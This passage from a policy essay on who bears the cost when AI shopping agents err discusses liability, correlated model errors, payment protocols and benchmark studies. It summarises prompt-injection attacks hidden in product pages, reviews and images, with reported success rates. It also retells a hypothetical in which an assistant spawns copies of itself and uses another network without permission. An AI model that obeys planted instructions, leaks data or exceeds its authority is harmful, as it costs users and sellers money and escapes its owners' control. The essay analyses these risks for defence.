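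Insurers have a further problem because agents' mistakes, unlike most car crashes, aren't independent. The booking company normally makes about 11 errors a day. If a faulty update made one booking in ten go wrong, it would make about 550 in a day, at a cost of roughly €211,000. Other companies that used the same model might see a similar rise in errors on the same day, leaving an insurer with claims from many of them at once.

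No single candidate is right for every mistake:

| What went wrong | Who could probably have prevented it most cheaply |
|---|---|
| An agent changed the date that Ana gave | That agent's provider |
| Ana gave no date and the assistant didn't ask | The assistant's provider |
| Ana approved a wrong date that the screen clearly showed | Ana |
| The price exceeded the limit in a signed mandate | The wallet or bank that had to check the limit |
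| A dishonest shop manipulated the agent | The shop, or the provider if the shop has vanished |
| The agent paid after Ana had told her bank to stop it | The bank |

These cases take time and evidence to settle, and Ana shouldn't have to wait for the result. The European rule for licensed payment firms offers a practical model, in which the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the provider, unless the provider can prove that its software followed her instructions. Banks would need a contract or a law that gives them this claim, and providers would need enough capital or insurance to meet it, which would be expensive for small ones. Under this model, a customer who runs her own agent at home would bear the risk of its mistakes, which seems fair as long as her bank tells her so before she connects it.

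## Where the comparison with finance fails

When a bank refunds Ana and reclaims the money from a provider, it relies on financial tracing, which follows a payment back to someone who can answer for it. Tracing works in finance because the people and companies it leads to are fairly predictable, have something to lose, have trouble avoiding banks, and mostly act separately, and because the harm they do is usually financial. Each of these assumptions is weaker for agents.

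### Valid credentials and hostile text

A bank's risk ratings work fairly well for people because their habits change slowly. Someone who has received a salary and paid rent from the same account for ten years is unlikely to start laundering money next week. But an agent's behaviour can change after it reads one sentence that a stranger wrote on a product page, even though its credentials stay valid.

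Researchers at Microsoft and Arizona State University built a simulated market to study how agents behave in trade. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave each customer an assistant agent and each restaurant or building contractor a service agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a place with live music, and the assistant would search, ask questions, compare offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

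utility = value × fit − price

Fit was 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it didn't. The value was twice the average price of the items. If the flautas cost $11 on average, an assistant that met every requirement for $10 scored 12, while one that paid $10 at a restaurant without the required live music scored −10.

The better agents, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came very close to the highest possible total when the search gave them the three best matches. The researchers then tested dishonest business descriptions. Some claimed false awards or invented large numbers of happy customers, some warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, and some contained fake system instructions to choose the business.

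Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically immune to these attacks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, although fake emergency instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. Fake instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest business. None of the attacks required a stolen key or a false identity.

Agents did worse on realistic shop pages. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two browser agents, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a simulated online shop. They hid instructions only where an ordinary reviewer or seller could write. Between 42% and 69% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the agent and model. Attacks on the user worked about half the time, and the agent usually completed the user's task as well, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

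The attacks worked best when they stayed close to the user's request. Instructions to buy the attacker's product succeeded in 71% of runs with one agent and 79% with the other when that product was the kind the user wanted, but in only 31% and 28% when it was something else. A payment mandate would often fail to catch the more successful attacks, because a slightly different product at an acceptable price can meet all of the mandate's limits.

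Newer models aren't always safer. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions, found that attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5 and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4, but only 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

Sellers can also influence agents without hidden instructions. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much a single sales sentence is worth. They showed a model two matching products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price in steps. They defined the sentence's value as the smallest price premium at which the model chose that product in at most half of the trials.

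For GPT-4o, a claim that the product was a best-seller with over 10,000 customers was worth 12.9% of the price, or about $17 on a $130 item. A recommendation by experts was worth 19.8%, but a warning that few were left in stock was worth only 1.6%. For Claude Sonnet, the best-seller claim was worth only 1.8%. Such claims may be true and useful, so paying more because of them isn't necessarily a mistake. But the seller controls them, and they can change a purchase without breaking any rule that a bank checks.

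Pictures can have the same effect. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), a simulated seller subtly altered a photo of a candy watch so that a model would process it like a photo of an Apple Watch. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than its competitors.

The best reply is that developers are getting much better at stopping hidden instructions. VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For its successor, Opus 5, the rate was zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 also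 resists attacks in the chat itself well, but does worse when they arrive through tools and outside content. That weakness matters for shopping agents because they constantly have to read outside content.

A perfect result in 129 scenarios still leaves room for failures. An agent that failed in 1% of such scenarios would pass all 129 about 27% of the time (0.99^129 ≈ 0.27). Attackers also adapt once they know the defences. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that training has made attacks much harder, but still advises against using these systems where an attack could do irreversible damage. In his view, even 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated one will fail.

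People can be manipulated too, as the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance showed. In *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, Constantin (2026) describes five months of preparation. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. In September, a fake recruiter approached another engineer, who went through several rounds of interviews and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's AI tools to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to empty the exchange's wallets.

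In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, says that the victim's AI tool was the only new element and that no other step needed a model. The attackers may just have used the tool as an employee would, so the theft is weak evidence about hidden instructions. It is better evidence that a valid identity, human or software, is little proof of who is in control. But the fake recruiter needed several interviews to fool one engineer, whereas a sentence on a product page can reach every agent that visits the page.

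### Deterring software that has nothing to lose

Arbel and colleagues begin their paper with a story set in 2030. Someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection, and the assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and calls in agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then, some of the agents have stopped running, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection. Even if investigators could identify that agent, they could not fine or imprison it.

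Banks trace payments partly so that the authorities can punish someone, and the prospect of punishment discourages others. The economist Gary Becker put this into a simple model in 1968. A rational person won't commit an offence if:

chance of punishment × size of penalty > gain from the offence

A trader can lose savings, a licence and a career. An agent has none of these to lose, so there is no penalty unless the law holds a person or company behind it responsible. A bad trust rating could limit what the agent may do, but its operator may be able to register a new agent under another name.

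The threat therefore has to influence the provider or the principal. Only the provider can correct a fault in the software, and it has a financial reason to do so only if it expects to pay for enough of the damage. The booking company in the earlier example could spend €200,000 a year on a date check that would prevent €1.155 million in customers' losses. Even if the law makes the company liable, the check pays for itself only if customers would otherwise recover at least 17% of those losses through claims. If only one customer in ten claims successfully, the check saves the company €115,500, so the company has no financial reason to install it.

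A court could award ten times the loss to make up for the nine in ten customers who don't claim. This stops working when the award exceeds what the company can pay. A start-up with €50,000 in the bank has little more to fear from a €5 million judgment than from one for €50,000.

Arbel and colleagues raise the deeper problem that a capable agent may use a harmful method to reach its goal without telling anyone. Punishing the owner can't prevent a decision that the owner couldn't reasonably have foreseen or stopped. Their A-corp is meant to deter its agents directly by giving them assets to lose. But this would deter an agent only if it plans far enough ahead to take the loss into account, and a short-lived booking agent may not.

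The law already handles a similar problem with employees. A bank clerk who sends €2 million to the wrong account can't repay it, so the employer bears the loss and has a reason to train and supervise its clerks. After the theft, Binance, which ran the AI tool, promised in its *Security Incident Update* to cover all losses from its emergency fund and its own money, so customers didn't need the tool itself to have assets.

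Software also has an advantage over employees because a provider can correct every copy of an agent at once. Deterrence matters less when someone can reliably repair or switch off whatever caused the harm. The difficult cases involve agents with no solvent company behind them, such as one that a fraudster runs from home in another country.

### Payments that avoid the bank

Customer checks in finance rely on gatekeepers that most money has to pass through, but an agent can bypass several of them. Anyone with a suitable computer can run an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, so there may be no provider to check the user. The agent can also pay from a self-held cryptocurrency wallet, which the owner controls with a key and which needs no bank account.

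The payment protocol x402 lets such an agent buy things from other software:

1. The agent asks a server for a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with the web's standard code 402, "payment required", along with a price and a wallet address.
3. The agent signs a payment in stablecoins and repeats its request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server, or a company that does this for it, checks the payment and sends it to the blockchain, the public ledger that records the transfer.
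5. The server sends the forecast.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* points out that in ordinary finance, software can't become a counterparty until someone opens an account and passes customer checks. On public blockchains, a program can already control an address and trade from it without anyone opening an account or giving a name. The paper therefore predicts that agents will try out new kinds of finance there first, but doesn't suggest that this is safer.

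Avoiding the bank doesn't necessarily mean avoiding everyone who might ask for a name. For most of what people buy, the seller still needs to know something about the customer:

| Purchase | Who the agent still has to deal with |
|---|---|
| Plane ticket | An airline, which needs the passenger's name |
| Shoes | A shop and a delivery company, which need an address |
| Computing power | A cloud company, which may or may not ask who is renting |
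| Data or an answer from an AI model | A server, which may need only the payment |
| One cryptocurrency for another | Possibly just a program on a blockchain |

Ana's assistant would gain little anonymity by paying for her flight from a private wallet. The airline would have her name, and it has a bank account and regulators of its own. The same is true of nearly all ordinary shopping. The exceptions are mostly things that one program can deliver to another. These are probably a small part of commerce, but an agent that sends out scams may need only computing power, data and a way to receive money.

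The companies that issue the large stablecoins can freeze them even in private wallets, and they did so on the day of the Binance theft. *Binance flags 'potential security issue,' says approximately $6.3 billion impacted* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Circle froze more than $800 million and Tether more than $1.5 billion. By 3 November, issuers and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, according to Constantin.

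That response was impressive, but it left more than half the money out of reach. It also followed one of the largest thefts on record, with the whole industry watching. No issuer will mount a similar effort over a 39-cent payment for data, or over a thousand of them, and Bitcoin has no issuer that could freeze it. Criminals who want to spend stolen cryptocurrency on a house usually still need an exchange and a bank, so checks at that point keep much of their value, but they come too late to stop what the agent did.

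### One model and a million customers

Banks can cope with their customers' mistakes because most of the mistakes happen independently. Suppose a million people each buy something on the same day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ordering the wrong thing. They will make about 1,000 mistakes, and almost always between 900 and 1,100. A bank can hire enough staff to handle that many, and an insurer can set a price for covering them.

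If all these people use the same model, their mistakes may be linked, as with the booking company's faulty update. For N customers who each make a mistake with probability p, the variance of the total, which measures how much it fluctuates, is:

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between any two customers' mistakes, which is zero if the mistakes are independent. In the example, independent mistakes give a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 32. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to about 3,160. The average is still 1,000 mistakes a day, but most days would have far fewer and a few would have many thousands.

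Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for real purchases. Experiments do show that copies of a model share the same preferences, and that some preferences are common to many models. In the simulated market by Bansal and colleagues, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third. This gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In its most balanced result, GPT-4.1 still chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. If real agents behave like this, a contractor would gain more by responding faster than by lowering prices.

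Other preferences depend on the model. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that different models produce very different market shares for the same set of products. So when a large provider switches models, some sellers could lose many of their customers overnight without changing anything.

Sellers can exploit these preferences efficiently. Buecheler and colleagues tested nine sales sentences on GPT-4o, then retested the strongest. Its effect was 13.3 percentage points larger than the average of the nine. A seller needs to do this search only once per model and can then use the winning sentence on everyone whose agent runs on that model. If 100,000 people each paid $17 too much for headphones, they would lose $1.7 million in total. Each would have received working headphones within the spending limit, so few would complain, and their banks would see nothing unusual.

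People also make the same mistakes at the same time, as in a bank run. Card networks already look for patterns across many banks, and they could also compare purchases by model and version if each order included them. Meta could do much of this alone, since its Muse placed more than half of the agent orders that Forter counted in late November.

Providers can also limit the damage from a faulty update by giving it to a few customers first. If an update made 10% of a million daily purchases go wrong, releasing it to only 1% of customers would reduce the first day's mistakes from 100,000 to about 1,000. A gradual release doesn't help with a preference that a model has had from the start, because no sudden change would reveal it. Someone has to test for it, as these researchers did.

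### Harm without an amount

Suppose Ana gives her assistant a spending limit of zero and asks it only to look at hotels. It could still give a booking site her passport number, accept terms that send all disputes to private arbitration, promise a hotel that she will arrive before ten, or ask for a quiet room near a particular cancer clinic. Any of these could cause her trouble, but none involves a payment, so neither her wallet nor her bank has anything to check.

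Financial safeguards almost always rely on amounts. Banks limit daily spending, report transfers above a threshold and cap what a customer can lose to fraud. This works because sums of money can be added together and losses can be repaid. Personal information is different because two facts that are harmless separately may reveal an illness when a company combines them, and nobody can make the company's employees forget what they have read.

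The shopping tests by Wang and colleagues included several harms of this kind. Some hidden instructions were designed to make the agent reveal personal, order or payment details, and each type of attack worked in a noticeable share of runs. Others made agents distort product reviews and ratings or cancel orders to hurt a seller. Attacks on sellers succeeded most often, at rates of 60% with one agent and 57% with the other. A spending limit on the buyer's card does not help a seller whose rating has fallen because of false reviews.

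Agents that sell things can also make false promises. *BazaarBench* (2026) simulates a second-hand market in which the rules tell agents to list only items they own, describe their condition truthfully and keep personal information private. In one version, 20 of the 100 agents also get sales targets. In another, those 20 are told to make money through tactics such as overstating the condition of their goods. All versions start from the same saved market, so the researchers can attribute differences to the instructions. The simulation measures broken rules directly, which is useful when the damage has no obvious price.

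The best reply is that permission can name kinds of acts, as a power of attorney does, instead of setting an amount. Ana could allow her assistant to give airlines her name and date of birth but forbid it to share anything about her health. Ordinary software could enforce part of this. If a digital wallet holds her passport number and releases it only to companies she has approved, no hidden instruction can make the assistant reveal it to anyone else.

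Promises and questions are harder to control. "She'll be there before ten" may be small talk or a condition of the booking, depending on the rest of the conversation. The request for a room near the clinic reveals something about Ana's health without including a medical record that a filter could block. The assistant usually can't book anything without accepting terms of service, so forbidding it to accept them would make it useless.

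Courts can award compensation for some of these harms afterwards, as the tribunal did when Air Canada's chatbot promised a refund. Consumer law can also prevent some of them. Under EU law, unfair terms that a consumer had no chance to negotiate don't bind the consumer, and this should protect Ana just as well when her assistant clicks "accept". The rule doesn't cover every unfavourable term, and it doesn't protect a business whose agent agrees to a bad contract.

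### What better engineering could repair

Correlated errors are the easiest of these problems to fix because the methods already exist. Providers can release updates gradually, test models for shared preferences and look for patterns across customers. They may need a legal duty to share what they find with banks and competitors.

Engineering has also made manipulation through text much less common, but it probably can't eliminate the problem while agents have to read what strangers write. For purchases, that may be good enough. If an attack succeeds 0.5% of the time and the agent can spend at most €400, each attempt costs the user at most €2 on average, which a bank or an insurer could cover much as it covers card fraud. This calculation doesn't work for a disclosure that nobody can undo.

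Harms that have no monetary amount are only partly repairable. Software can keep a passport number away from an agent, but it can't reliably identify which sentences are binding promises or which innocent-looking questions reveal sensitive information. Legislators and courts will have to decide which of an agent's promises bind its principal.

Better engineering can't give an agent something to lose in the way a person has. Logs and signatures can help identify the company responsible, but only the law can make that company pay, and only if it has the money. Engineering also can't force everyone to use a gatekeeper when open-weight models and private wallets are freely available. Governments can put duties on the cloud companies, stablecoin issuers, exchanges and shops that these agents still need, but an agent that needs none of them will remain largely beyond government control.
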